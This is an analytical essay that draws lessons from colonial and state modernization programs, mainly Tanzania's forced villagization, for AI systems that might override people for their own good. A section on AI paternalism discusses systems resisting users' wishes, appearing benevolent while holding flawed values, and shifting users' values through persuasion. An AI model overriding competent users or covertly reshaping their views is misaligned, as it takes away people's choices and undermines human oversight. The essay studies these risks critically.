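# What colonial and state-led modernization programs teach about AI systems that intervene for people's good

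## The programs, the evidence and the question about AI

A modernization program is an organized attempt by a state or colonial power to change how people live, farm, learn or treat illness, with the stated aim of improving their lives. Governments ran a great many of these programs in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, vaccinating villages, moving farmers into planned settlements, building new capitals and putting children in schools their parents had not asked for. Most of the programs were top-down, meaning that the people whose lives they changed did not design them. Some did roughly what their planners hoped, others wasted large sums of money, and a few killed very large numbers of people.

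Historians, anthropologists and economists have argued for decades about why some of these programs succeeded and others failed. Their debate is now also relevant to AI, because AI systems may become capable enough to run such programs themselves. The developers of these systems mostly want them to benefit people, and many colonial doctors and socialist planners also meant to help.

### Three kinds of program

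The definition depends on a program's stated purpose, whether or not the officials behind it were sincere. It includes a school that a colonial government also used as a source of cheap clerks, but not a rubber quota that soldiers enforced at gunpoint, which is plain extraction. Some administrators believed in what they were doing, some used improvement as cover, and the same official could do both.

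Colonial "civilizing" projects came first, lasting from the nineteenth century until about the Second World War, and much longer in some places. European governments, churches and settler states set out to change the religion, language, dress and working habits of people they considered backward. Examples include mission schools in Africa and the boarding schools to which the United States and Canada sent Indigenous children. Campaigns against sleeping sickness, a parasitic disease spread by tsetse flies, began in the same period. French medical teams in central Africa examined and injected whole villages, often without consent.

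Around 1940 Britain and France began to spend large sums on production and living standards in their colonies, partly to justify keeping them. Agronomists and engineers took over much of the role that missionaries had played. The best-known of these projects is the Groundnut Scheme, a British attempt in the late 1940s to grow peanuts on a vast scale in Tanganyika, now mainland Tanzania.

Independent states then ran their own programs, some larger than anything the empires had tried. Brazil built a planned capital, Brasília, on a thinly settled plateau. In 1958 China launched the Great Leap Forward, a drive to collectivize farming and industrialize quickly, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed. In the 1970s Tanzania moved several million rural people into planned villages, a policy known as villagization.

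These planners answered to different people. Colonial subjects could not vote out a district officer, though the late-colonial schemes did face questions about spending from parliament and newspapers at home. The leaders of independent states claimed to act for their own citizens, and that claim had some force even where elections were not free. Yet their plans often resembled colonial ones, and British officials had been grouping Africans into new settlements long before Tanzania's government did. Foreign rule explains much about the colonial cases, but it cannot fully explain why the programs failed.

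### How researchers judge a program decades later

Measuring a program's effect requires knowing what would have happened to the same people without it, which nobody can observe. Researchers look for a substitute, usually other people whom the program missed, but programs rarely miss people at random. Missionaries, for example, tended to settle where the climate was healthy and a river or road made supply easy. If towns near old missions are richer today, the reason may be the mission schools or the river. Crediting a program with differences that existed before it arrived is called selection bias.

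Selection bias can also make a program look less effective than it was. Health teams go where disease is worst, so the districts they treat can look sicker than the ones they skip even when the treatment works. Surveys taken long afterwards have a subtler selection bias, because they reach only the people who survived and stayed, or their descendants.

The cleanest remedy is a randomized trial. A researcher might take 200 villages and pick 100 at random to get the program. Because the choice doesn't depend on rivers, soil or ambitious headmen, the two groups start out alike on average, and a later gap too large to be luck is the program's effect. Development economists have run many such trials since the 1990s, on programs such as deworming pills, cash grants and new teaching methods. However, nobody tested Brasília or the Great Leap Forward this way, and a trial in a few carefully supervised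 villages gives limited guidance about what happens when a ministry takes the same idea to a whole country.

For older programs, researchers depend on natural experiments, in which a historical accident exposed some people to a program but not others like them. A colonial border may cut through a region whose inhabitants shared a language and a way of farming, or a campaign may run out of money halfway down its list of villages. Researchers then have to search archives for evidence that chance determined who was exposed. If officials put the most cooperative villages at the top of the list, later differences between the villages can't be attributed to the program alone.

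Difference-in-differences uses four numbers to compare two groups that did not start out equal. In this invented example, one district gets a literacy campaign and its neighbor does not.

| Share of adults who can read | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| District with the campaign | 20% | 35% | +15 points |
| District without it | 30% | 38% | +8 points |

Literacy rose by 15 points in the campaign's district and by 8 points in the neighboring district, which had no campaign, so the estimated effect is 15 − 8 = 7 points. The "after" column alone would suggest that the campaign did harm, since its district ends up 3 points behind, while the first row alone would credit the campaign with all 15 points. The estimate is valid only if the two districts would have improved by the same amount without the campaign. Researchers check this by looking at whether literacy was rising at the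 same rate in both districts in earlier years. They also need to know the local history to tell whether something else, such as a new railway, reached only one of the districts during the campaign.

Instrumental variables are the easiest of these tools to misuse. An instrument is something that influenced whether people took part in a program but affected their later lives in no other way. Suppose 60% of children in villages within a day's walk of a school attended it, compared with 20% in villages further off, and adults from the nearer villages now earn 8% more on average. If schooling is the only reason for the earnings gap, it comes from the extra 40 children schooled in every 100, so the effect per child schooled is 8 ÷ 0.4, or about 20%.

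The estimate depends mostly on that "if". Villages near the school may also have been near the market, in which case the 20% partly reflects the value of selling vegetables. No statistical test can fully rule this out, so disputes over such studies tend to become disputes about how a place worked in 1920. The estimate also covers only the children whose attendance depended on distance, not those who would have gone or stayed away regardless.

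Two more cautions apply to nearly all the long-run studies. Neighboring places resemble one another, so a hundred districts may provide much less independent evidence than a hundred unrelated places would. The methods also measure average effects on recorded outcomes, typically income, schooling or health. A finding that a boarding school raised its pupils' earnings would not settle whether anyone had the right to take the children.

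### What a list of famous failures can establish

Much of the best writing on modernization programs consists of case studies of disasters. The political scientist James C. Scott, who popularized the term "high modernism" for strong confidence that experts can redesign society on scientific principles, chose his main cases because they had failed. Studying failures is a sensible way to learn how programs fail, but it cannot show how often they do.

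Suppose governments ran 1,000 top-down programs and 100 of them failed badly. A historian who writes about ten of those failures will produce an accurate and alarming book, but she could have written the same book if 900 had failed. To judge how often such programs fail, readers also need to know how many succeeded, which is hard to find out because people stop noticing programs that work, such as sewers. Some failures are missing from the record too, because officials hid them and the people who suffered often left no written account.

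Even a reliable failure rate would not show that top-down control was at fault. We would also need to know how often programs that local people designed failed, and roughly what happened in places that governments left alone. Confident planners and straight lines on a map appear in the failures, but they may be just as common in the successes, in which case they explain little about why programs failed.

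The famous cases show that certain disasters are possible and how they happened. Their most important use may be to show how bad the worst outcomes get. If one program in a hundred ends like the Great Leap Forward, decent average results from the other ninety-nine do little to make up for it. Anyone deciding how much power to give a planner needs to know both the usual result and the worst one, and the case studies are much better evidence about the worst.

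### The question about AI

Suppose an AI system means well, is more capable than the people it serves, and can act on them at scale. Which causes of past failure would remain?

The first supposition is generous, because methods for aligning AI systems with human intentions are imperfect and a system could appear to mean well without doing so. Granting it anyway sets aside the programs that went wrong because officials really wanted land, labor or promotion. The most relevant historical cases are then those in which the planners were probably sincere and the programs still failed.

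A "more capable" AI system here means one that is better at predicting, planning and carrying out most tasks. It would be less likely to plant a crop where the rainfall does not suit it, but it would not automatically know what people want, or unrecorded facts about their fields and families. One of the main points in dispute is how much of this knowledge a more capable system would gain.

Acting at scale requires authority as well as skill. An AI system has broad powers if it can change the conditions of many people's lives without a human approving each step. A system that drafts plans for a minister to accept or reject does not have such powers, however good its plans are, though the minister's approval is only a formality if every plan is accepted. Some explanations of past failures have less to do with the planner's motives and ability than with whether people could refuse, complain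 and be heard, or remove whoever was in charge. A kinder and more intelligent planner would not obviously make any of these possible.

### What authority governments have given AI so far

As of late 2026, governments use AI widely but have delegated very little to it. OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 review of 200 government uses, found that 57% aimed to automate, streamline or tailor processes and services. The review found fewer uses in policymaking and the oversight of government, and many of the systems ran on fixed rules or older machine learning. In the cases that have made headlines since then, the title given to an AI system often doesn't match the power it has.

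Albania is the plainest example. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, until then a digital assistant on the government's online portal, as a cabinet minister who would make public tenders "100% incorruptible". According to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), the decree appointing the cabinet did not list Diella among the ministers. It made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister", and Albania's constitution requires ministers to be natural persons. DW found no evidence that Diella had a real decision-making role. Rama later presented a new procurement model and promised that AI would support every stage while people made the decisions, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. Diella is to oversee the drafting of specifications, the calculation of price ceilings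 and the evaluation of bids, but the government was only then ready to start building the system.

Kazakhstan went a step further on paper. Its state-owned wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced in *First in the Region* (2025) that an AI system called SKAI had joined its board with voting rights. SKAI analyzes regulations and the board's decisions since 2008, and had taken part in six meetings by the time of the fund's annual report. The prime minister chairs the board, and the fund's *Board of Directors* lists SKAI as one of eight members. SKAI could decide a close question with its vote, but it cannot act alone.

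The US state of Utah has already delegated a narrower task to AI. State officials can waive laws for promising AI products, and in January 2026 they let a chatbot called Doctronic renew prescriptions. It confirms the patient's identity, asks about medical history, checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription and, if nothing looks wrong, sends the renewal to a pharmacy. It refers harder requests to a human doctor. In the program's first phase, doctors reviewed every renewal, but by July the company behind the chatbot expected to drop that review soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The head of the state's medical licensing board said that he and his colleagues had learned of the program from the news, and 11 board members asked the state to halt it.

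In October, Utah instead added three pilots, covering first-time acne prescriptions, further refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The acne system works under physician oversight, with three stages of review (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). Within its narrow task, a fully automated refill service would meet the test of acting without human approval of each step. It would still be far from having broad powers, and patients choose to use it.

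The United Arab Emirates has the largest ambitions. In April 2026 its government set out to move half of its sectors and services to agentic AI "for autonomous execution and decision-making" within two years. Agentic AI systems carry out chains of tasks on their own. Ministers' performance reviews will take into account how fast they adopt it, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. In November the Cabinet approved a strategy whose targets include cutting the time government operations take by at least half, Gokulan reported in *UAE's next AI leap*.

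A later federal decree-law allows federal bodies to use AI in making decisions without amending each statute, but AI systems may not exercise discretionary powers, and using them does not count as delegating authority. The law also requires human oversight in proportion to the risk, preserves the right to challenge decisions, and entitles people to know when AI played a substantive part in a decision with legal consequences, according to Al Amir, in *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities*. It appears to allow light supervision where a rule determines the outcome, such as a permit that anyone who meets the listed conditions must receive. How much human judgment remains in practice will depend partly on officials whose reviews reward speed and whose two-year period ends in April 2028.

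## The argument for intervening for people's own good

The best reason to give an AI system more power than Utah or the United Arab Emirates has allowed is that people might be better off. Colonial officials gave the same reason for governing people who had not chosen them. Philosophers call interfering with people for their own good paternalism, and they have found most of its weak points through long debate.

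### What counts as paternalism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002) defines an act as paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, that person has not consented, and the only reason for the act is a belief that the person will be better off. A law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets for their own safety meets all three conditions.

Quarantining a plague patient is not paternalism, because the purpose is to protect the neighbors. Explaining how cholera spreads and then leaving the family to decide is not paternalism either, because it doesn't interfere with anyone's liberty. Nor is digging a well at a village's request.

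These distinctions are less clear in real programs. Treating a sleeping sickness patient helps the patient and protects the neighbors from infection, so French doctors could defend forced injections on either ground. Requests can be just as unclear. A headman may have asked for the well while the women who carried the water wanted it somewhere else.

Paternalists disagree about how far they may go. Soft paternalism allows a bystander to hold a man back from a damaged bridge only long enough to make sure he knows about the damage, while hard paternalism sometimes allows the bystander to stop him even if he knows. Paternalists also disagree about whether they may override a person's goals or only his way of pursuing them. Weak paternalism would let officials force better seed on a farmer who wants a bigger harvest. Strong paternalism would also let them make him grow cotton for sale when he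 would rather have the free time, on the grounds that he wants the wrong things. Modernization programs often relied on the strong version, because their planners hoped to change what people valued.

Paternalism does not require force either. *Internal and External Paternalism* starts from a definition that also covers interfering with how a person makes decisions. An AI system could do that without forbidding anything, for example by choosing which facts a person sees.

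### Mill's exception and the "sacred trust"

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill made the classic attack on paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that society may compel a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, and that the adult's own good is a reason to argue or plead with him but never justifies forcing him.

Mill then exempted children from this principle, along with whole peoples he considered to be in a kind of childhood. "Despotism is a legitimate mode of government in dealing with barbarians," he wrote, provided it aims at their improvement and actually achieves it. This justification ends once a people can improve through free and equal discussion, which Mill thought every nation relevant to his essay had long been able to do. He had recently retired after 35 years with the East India Company, which had governed much of India.

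A despot who means well but fails doesn't meet these conditions, so a forced resettlement that left people hungrier would have been illegitimate even by Mill's standard. But nobody can know in advance whether a program will meet that standard. Mill also named no one but the ruler to judge when the subjects had outgrown despotism, and a ruler has reasons to keep deciding that they haven't. Parents, by contrast, lose their authority when a child reaches an age fixed by law.

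Two years later, in *Considerations on Representative Government*, Mill gave the idea its most attractive form. He argued that a good native despot is a rare accident, but that a more advanced country should be able to supply good rulers constantly, and that they would already know what had worked elsewhere. He called a ruling country that did not even aim at this a selfish usurper.

Mill then explained why it would be so hard to do. Foreign rulers "do not feel with the people", and they learn slowly and imperfectly what an ordinary local knows almost by instinct. They depend on local informants without knowing which ones to trust, and tend to pick servile ones. Their subjects doubt that strangers mean them any good. Supervision by Parliament would not solve this, since it would make officials in India answer to a British public that knew very little about India. Mill still supported colonial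 rule, though its later critics made many of the same points.

After the First World War, the victors wrote a similar idea into international law. Article 22 of the League of Nations Covenant covered territories that Germany and the Ottoman Empire had lost and that were home to "peoples not yet able to stand by themselves". It described the well-being and development of these peoples as "a sacred trust of civilization". "Advanced nations" would act as their guardians, called mandatories, on the League's behalf.

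The Covenant graded these peoples by their supposed stage of development. It provisionally recognized some formerly Ottoman communities as independent nations and made their wishes a principal consideration in choosing a mandatory. It made no such promise to the peoples of Central Africa, and it allowed South West Africa, now Namibia, to be governed as an integral part of the mandatory's territory.

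Each mandatory power had to send the League an annual report, which a permanent commission examined. This was more outside scrutiny than most colonies had. But the article gave the inhabitants no part in the reporting and set no date or test for ending the guardianship. The paragraph on Central Africa that prohibited the slave trade also guaranteed League members equal trading opportunities there.

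### Five premises

Mill's exception and the mandates rest on roughly the same argument, which has five premises:

1. The intervener knows better than the people what is good for them.
2. It can bring that good about.
3. Its motives are good and will stay good.
4. The people would endorse the result later.
5. The gain outweighs the wrong of overriding them.

The full argument needs all five premises, so a planner can be fairly confident in each one and still be wrong to feel confident in the whole. If each premise independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Someone who judges actions purely by their results could drop the premise about later endorsement, which would raise the chance to about 41%. These figures are only illustrative, because real programs don't come with such precise odds.

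Outsiders know some things better than the people they are trying to help. A family can't see the bacteria in its well, however long it has lived there, and people everywhere make predictable mistakes about their own interests, such as saving too little for old age. But a planner can know how to prevent cholera without knowing how much a family should give up to avoid it, because that depends on what the family cares about. Residents of a village may not want to leave their ancestors' graves to live beside a road, even if the planner is right that they would get a clinic there.

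States can do things that no household can, such as vaccinating a whole region, but they can also fail because they lack the local facts on which a plan depends. Even if some paternalistic programs do good, officials may be unable to tell in advance which ones will. A flat ban could then produce better results than case-by-case judgment. *Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) includes a version of this argument among the main liberal objections. The objection is weaker where an intervention has a long record, as smallpox vaccination did by 1900, and stronger for a new kind of village or farm.

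The premise about motives also has some support. Many missionaries and colonial doctors risked their lives for the people they served, and a vaccine works whatever the governor's reasons for paying for it. Mixed motives matter more when self-interest shapes what officials consider good for people. In 1894 Cecil Rhodes, then prime minister of the Cape Colony, argued that a tax on African men who did not leave home to work would teach them the dignity of labor, but the colony's employers also wanted workers. Rhodes may have believed his argument, since officials who need miners find it easy to believe that mining is good for people. Officials who have staked their country's reputation on a program are also slow to see that it is failing. And sincere founders cannot ensure that their successors, who inherit the same powers, will be sincere too.

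Intervening for people's own good seems easier to justify if they later endorse it, since the justification then rests on their own judgment. Many adults, for example, are glad that somebody made them go to school. Some philosophers appeal instead to what people would agree to if they were well informed. We might all accept a seat-belt law in advance, for instance, knowing that we tend to neglect the future.

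But a program can instill the values that later lead people to endorse it. Suppose a boarding school takes a girl at six and replaces her language and religion. At forty she approves of what it did, but she is judging by standards the school gave her. Had she stayed at home, she might have approved of that life just as sincerely, so her approval can't show which life was better. Imagined consent avoids this problem, but the intervener usually does the imagining. Endorsement counts for more when people knew the alternative well and could safely have said no, and few programs met both conditions.

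The remaining objection is that overriding people wrongs them. But if an unwanted injection saves a child's life, the gain looks far larger than the wrong. Interference can also sometimes protect a person's future freedom, and Mill used that reasoning to argue against letting people sell themselves into slavery. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, finds two arguments in Mill, one from good consequences and one from the absolute value of free choice. The argument from consequences supports only a presumption against interfering, which a large enough benefit can outweigh. Dworkin thinks that even the argument from free choice allows some paternalism.

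Followers of Immanuel Kant tend to be less flexible. For them, forcing a competent adult to accept a benefit, however large, fails to respect that adult as a rational agent. Another difficulty is easy to miss in arguments about single patients. A program that overrides 1,000 families may help 900 and ruin 100, and the satisfaction of the 900 does not compensate the families who were ruined.

### When an AI system may resist what a user wants

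Most AI systems today act on a user's request, so they risk paternalism mainly when they refuse or steer the user elsewhere. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems should support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. Flourishing is a broad term for a life that goes well in health, relationships, purpose and character. The group includes researchers at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

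The argument for intervening starts from the fact that people often choose things that are not good for them. A user may prefer flattery to the truth, and a system trained only to please will flatter them. Its proponents want AI systems to act like a good doctor or lawyer, who guides clients toward better outcomes but leaves the final choice to them.

Laukkonen and colleagues want models to learn to resist, when needed, a user's short-term preferences that conflict with long-term goals the user has stated. They call this consented guidance because the user has authorized the system to help. They call it technocratic imposition if somebody else defines or enforces the goals.

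That distinction is harder to apply than it looks. Suppose a man tells his AI assistant in January that he wants to stop gambling, and in June he asks it to place a bet. Resisting seems like guidance he consented to, but he may have changed his mind since. If he can switch the restriction off at once, it will hardly restrain him, but if he can't, the assistant is overriding a competent adult because of what he said in January. A one-day delay might be a fair compromise, provided he agreed to it when he set the restriction.

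Laukkonen and colleagues ask, but don't answer, what happens if the system's view of a person's long-term good contradicts everything the person wants. They also ask who has the standing to define flourishing, suggesting individuals, communities, AI companies and democratic institutions, among others. For much of the paper, they lean toward letting users and communities set the goals, with oversight spread across many bodies, rather than having a central authority or a few AI labs impose a definition on everyone. They accept government specifications for some public uses if the objectives are transparent and users have a real choice.

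Laukkonen and colleagues claim that any centralized attempt to define the good life "inevitably collapses into paternalism or authoritarianism", because the relevant knowledge is local and dispersed. That is a good reason to expect a central definition to fit many people badly, but it doesn't show that the collapse is inevitable. Their remedy also suits some systems better than others. People can choose an assistant whose values they like and leave it for another, but a system that manages a region's water cannot follow a different idea of the good life in each house. A community that sets the values may also be paternalistic toward its own members, especially those who would find it hard to leave.

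Other proposals are closer to soft paternalism. *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) considers a system that manages access to a user's brain data. If the user wants to share the data with an untrustworthy company, the system warns of the risk, checks that the user understands it, and then does as the user decides. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, takes a similar approach. Claude may express concern about a legal activity that is very dangerous, but it should respect the person's decision.

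*Position* (2026), a call to optimize language models for well-being, would let users choose how much a system pushes back, see its reasons and override it. *Position* concedes that even an opt-in design does not remove all paternalism, because somebody still has to decide which options to offer and which one comes first.

### What greater capability would change

A more capable AI system would mostly strengthen the premises about knowledge and ability. It would make better predictions and might learn a good deal about what individuals want. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) describes a system that infers users' motivations from their behavior, and warns that AI systems often phrase subjective judgments in an authoritative tone. Even if such a system correctly inferred that a woman works late because she fears losing her job, that would not establish whether she should quit.

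Greater capability does not improve a system's motives, and if its goals are flawed, pursuing them more effectively does more damage. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that imperfect training could leave a version of Claude with harmful values or mistaken views, and they want humans to be able to find and correct these. Even a system with no interest in money would belong to a company or ministry that has one. Askell and colleagues write that Claude is central to Anthropic's commercial success, which is central to its mission, though they do not want Claude to favor the company's interests when it helps people. Colonial programs also combined concern for people with the pursuit of revenue, and acknowledging both motives does not settle which would take priority in a conflict.

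Later endorsement may become less informative as AI improves. A more capable system could better predict what people will approve of, but it could also change what they approve of. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how real-world AI use can disempower people, has a category for cases where an AI system shifts a user's sense of right and wrong away from their authentic values. If 90% of a population approved of a system that had advised them daily for ten years, their approval might reflect its benefits or just its influence.

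In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", under which a superintelligent AI would not ask people what they want but would do what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed. Laukkonen and colleagues do not assume that those wishes would converge. Even if they did, the AI would be relying on its own forecast of people's consent instead of their actual consent, and that forecast would give it the authority to act.

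Greater capability changes the last premise least. It may increase the benefit of an intervention, but it does not make overriding people any less wrong, and the size of the benefit is irrelevant to anyone who treats autonomy as an absolute right. Greater capability could even weaken the case for compulsion. Mill excused despotism partly because he thought rulers of "backward" societies seldom had any choice of means. An AI system that could answer every parent's questions about a vaccine, in the parent's own language, would have much less need to force anyone. But such skilled persuasion is also dangerous because, as Askell and colleagues point out, a system that talks with so many people at once could have an outsized effect on society just by nudging them toward its own views.

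## Legibility: simplifying a society in order to administer it

To persuade or force people, a government first has to know who they are, where they live and roughly what they own. For most of history governments knew little of this. A tax collector in an eighteenth-century European village might find that families had no fixed surnames, that a bushel was bigger there than in the next valley, and that only the neighbors could explain who had the right to use which field. In *Seeing Like a State*, Scott (1998) describes such places as illegible to outsiders. He argues that much of modern government grew out of attempts to make them legible, and that these attempts also made some of the worst modernization programs possible.

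### From simple records to a simplified world

Scott's account starts with officials who record only the few facts that serve their purpose, such as how much tax a field can bear. A land register lists one owner for each plot, though one family may grow grain there, another may graze cattle on it after the harvest, and a widow may have the right to gather fallen fruit. Leaving out these details makes the register useful, because a clerk in the capital can then compare ten thousand plots he has never visited.

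The register then starts to change the village. Courts and tax offices deal only with the listed owner, so the widow's claim to the fruit weakens even if nobody meant to take it from her.

Some governments go further and rebuild a place to match their records. They lay out streets in a grid or move scattered families into standard villages. The details that officials ignored can then matter a great deal, because the place may have depended on them.

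Scott's short example is German forestry. In the late eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony learned to estimate a forest's timber by counting trees of a few standard sizes. Natural forests were awkward to count because they mixed species and ages, so over the following decades foresters replaced many of them with Norway spruce, all the same age and in straight rows. The new forests were easier to survey, fell and sell, and the first crop grew very well, partly because it grew in soil the old forest had built up.

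A crop of spruce takes about 80 years to mature, so nobody saw the trouble clearly until the second planting. By then the soil was poorer, and storms and insects did more damage than they had in the mixed forest. Scott cites timber losses of 20% to 30% in some stands. The foresters had cleared shrubs and dead wood because nobody bought them, not knowing how much the trees relied on this undergrowth and debris. Nearby villagers, who had used the old forest for firewood, grazing and medicinal plants, were worse off from the beginning.

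Scott does not object to legibility itself. A government can't vaccinate children it doesn't know about. The political scientist Henry Farrell notes in *High Modernism made our world* (Programmable Mutter) that Scott accepted, somewhat grudgingly, how much modern life depends on this kind of simplification. Legibility alone therefore can't explain the disasters.

### Four conditions for disaster

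According to Scott, the worst cases combine four conditions:

1. Officials have sorted people and nature into categories they can administer.
2. Planners believe in high modernism.
3. An authoritarian state is willing and able to impose the design by force.
4. Civil society, meaning the unions, churches, newspapers and other bodies outside the government, is too weak to resist.

Administrative order and high-modernist belief cannot be enough to cause disaster by themselves, because every rich democracy has a detailed census and many ambitious planners. Scott thinks disaster also requires a government that can use force freely against people who cannot organize, a situation that often follows war, revolution or colonial conquest. Tanzania provides unusually direct evidence on this claim, because its government pursued the same plan mostly by persuasion for about six years and then by force.

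### Tanzania's villages: from invitation to order

Julius Nyerere, Tanzania's first president, was a planner who meant well. *The Tanzanian peasant and Ujamaa* (Spalding, 1996) describes him as respected at home and abroad for his integrity and his devotion to Tanzanians. Most Tanzanians lived in scattered homesteads, and bringing a school, a clinic and clean water to each was far too expensive. Nyerere wanted families to live near these services in larger villages, where they would farm together, use modern methods and share what they produced. He called this *ujamaa*, Swahili for "familyhood", and hoped that people would come to feel the obligations of kinship toward a whole village and eventually the nation.

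*Les villages tanzaniens ujamaa 40 ans plus tard* (Askew, 2008) describes the plan's three stages. Families would first move into villages, willingly if possible. They would then start to farm some land in common, and communal farming would eventually replace most private farming.

Nyerere at first insisted on consent. He wrote that leaders could get people to develop themselves only "by education and leadership" (quoted in Good Authority's *What can you learn from a book about a historical policy*). Few people joined. At the end of 1968 there were 180 villages with 58,000 residents, according to Askew. The government then steered spending toward villages to attract more people, but the scholar Mahmood Mamdani, cited in African Arguments' *Tanzania*, estimates that only about half a million had joined by 1970, less than 5% of the mainland population.

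*Land Reform, Property Rights and Private Investment* (Makamu, 2016) gives two reasons for the low numbers. People were unsure what "living together" and "working together" would involve, and they soon realized that the promised services would not arrive at once. Their reluctance was, in effect, an opinion of the plan from the people who knew most about what they would lose by moving.

In 1973 the government made the move compulsory, although officials in some regions had already used force. It wanted the whole rural population in villages by the end of 1976. Makamu describes officials burning houses, ripping off roofs and removing doors and windows. Most families moved no more than five miles, but that was enough to turn a short walk to the fields into a long one.

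Estimates of how many people moved range from 5 million to 13 million. The political scientist Goran Hyden thought the government's figure of up to 13 million was exaggerated and proposed 5 million, without explaining how he had counted. Askew reports that other scholars estimated 9 or 10 million, while Makamu puts the number at about 11 million for the main two years of the campaign. By 1979 the government claimed that 13.9 million people, or 91% of the rural population, were in 8,200 new villages.

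Part of the disagreement probably comes from counting different things. A family could live in a registered village without having moved, because some regions had many villages before the campaign. Local officials were also eager to report success to their superiors.

Tundu Lissu, later a leading opposition politician, was six when officials decided to move the village of Mahambe to a barren site in a forest. Lissu told African Arguments that village elders traveled to the capital and got the decision reversed. Officials then declared Mahambe too small, because a planned village needed at least 250 households. The villagers used their contacts to have smaller settlements nearby demolished first and the residents added to Mahambe. Officials knocked down Mahambe's houses anyway, because they were too scattered and the wrong size, and the villagers rebuilt them in a straight line. Many residents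 would therefore appear in a count of people living in planned villages but not in a count of people who moved to a new site.

The standard layout gave each household two acres for a house and garden, around a 50-acre central area for the school, clinic and water supply. Farm blocks lay outside this ring, and the authorities chose the crop for each. Scott argues that officials favored roadside sites, which suited trucks and inspectors better than farmers. Lissu said of Mahambe that "those people making these decisions had never even been to the village."

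### What happened to the harvests

Communal farming never took hold. Villagers did just enough work on shared fields to avoid fines or prison, and put their effort into their own plots. In 1979, when about 90% of peasants lived in the new settlements, communal plots produced only 5% of the country's farm output, according to Makamu.

Total food production also fell badly while families were moving. According to Mamdani, Tanzania exported surplus maize in 1970 and imported 300,000 tons in 1974. Between 1970 and 1975, food production per person dropped back to its 1960 level.

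Besides the moves, Tanzania suffered a series of droughts in these years, and the world price of oil roughly quadrupled at the end of 1973. Expensive oil made it harder to pay for imported grain and to truck it around the country. But most Tanzanian farmers worked with hand hoes, so oil prices can explain little of the fall in the harvest.

Drought is harder to rule out because the dry years overlapped with the main campaign, and national totals can't separate their effects. Comparing districts that had the same rainfall but moved people at different times would help, but the district figures are too poor to do this convincingly. Many record only what farmers sold to the state marketing board, so they omit any maize that farmers ate or sold elsewhere because they disliked the official price.

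There is still good reason to think the moves themselves did damage. A 70-year-old herder in the Mwanza region remembered a lot of rain, and blamed the hunger on families losing land and having to rebuild their homes in the rainy season. According to Good Authority's summary of his book, the political scientist Leander Schneider lists lost houses, farmland and infrastructure among the causes of the food crisis, and adds that crowding exhausted the soil.

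Maize sales to the state recovered later in the 1970s, after better rains and higher official prices, even though most people still lived in the villages. This suggests that the upheaval of moving hurt harvests more than village life did. Drought would probably have caused some bad harvests anyway. The moves made them worse, but nobody has measured well by how much. Hunger also helped the government fill the villages, because officials gave food aid first to villages that farmed communally.

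### The same villages decades later

Makamu used national surveys from 2008, 2010 and 2012 to compare villages that the campaign had created with other villages in the same areas.

| Outcome | Difference in campaign villages |
|---|---|
| Owner can sell the land or borrow against it | +9.9 percentage points |
| Farmer uses improved maize seed | +21.9 points |
| Farmer leaves the plot fallow to recover | +4.5 points |
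| Farmer plants trees | +2.8 points |
| Household belongs to a savings or credit group | +4.0 points |
| A woman owns the plot | +3.7 points |
| Value of harvest per hectare | No detectable difference |

Makamu argues that farmers improved their land because the campaign replaced customary land rights, under which clan heads had allocated the land, with individual household plots. People who feel secure on their land have more reason to improve it. If Makamu is right, the program's most measurable benefit came through private property, which Nyerere had wanted to largely replace with communal farming. The improvements did not raise harvests, perhaps because planting trees and resting fields mainly conserve the land, or because farmers lacked labor and credit.

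Makamu argues that selection bias is unlikely in this comparison because families did not choose to move, but officials chose where to put the villages and may have picked better land. If 91% of rural people really lived in new villages by 1979, the places that escaped the campaign must also have been unusual. As a check, Makamu randomly labeled half of the comparison villages as campaign villages and found no differences between the halves. Random halves should be alike however the real campaign villages were chosen, so this check does not test for selection bias.

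Interviews give a more favorable picture of the villages than most of the scholarly literature. Askew's study, based on interviews with 26 people in 12 villages in the Mwanza region in 2006, supports this view without playing down the trauma of the moves. But people who disliked village life enough to leave were less likely to be interviewed. Lesira Samburi, a Maasai leader whose community's homesteads the government burned, told African Arguments that most of the community came to see that living together brought better services. Many Tanzanians also credit Nyerere's policies with creating a shared national identity.

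### Ethiopia and Mozambique

Ethiopia's military government ran a campaign of similar size, gathering roughly 12 million rural people from 1985 into villages laid out on a grid. Many went back to their old homes after the government dropped the policy in 1990. Officials promised better services, but in the east the villages also helped the army cut rebels off from local support. A separate program moved about 600,000 people from the famine-stricken north to the southwest, and tens of thousands of them died. The main village campaign disrupted farming in regions that had been feeding themselves, but it cannot have caused the famine, which had already begun.

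Mozambique's ruling party, Frelimo, promoted communal villages after independence in 1975, and by the early 1980s about 1.8 million people lived in them. Some were already in settlements where the Portuguese army had confined them during the independence war, and others had lost their homes to floods. A rebel army, Renamo, burned many of the villages and won some support from people who resented living there. The war with Renamo harmed farming so much that nobody can cleanly isolate the villages' effect on it.

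None of the three governments got the rise in farm output it had promised. Security was a larger motive in Ethiopia and Mozambique, so Tanzania is the better example of what can go wrong when planners are sincere.

### Does high modernism explain these cases?

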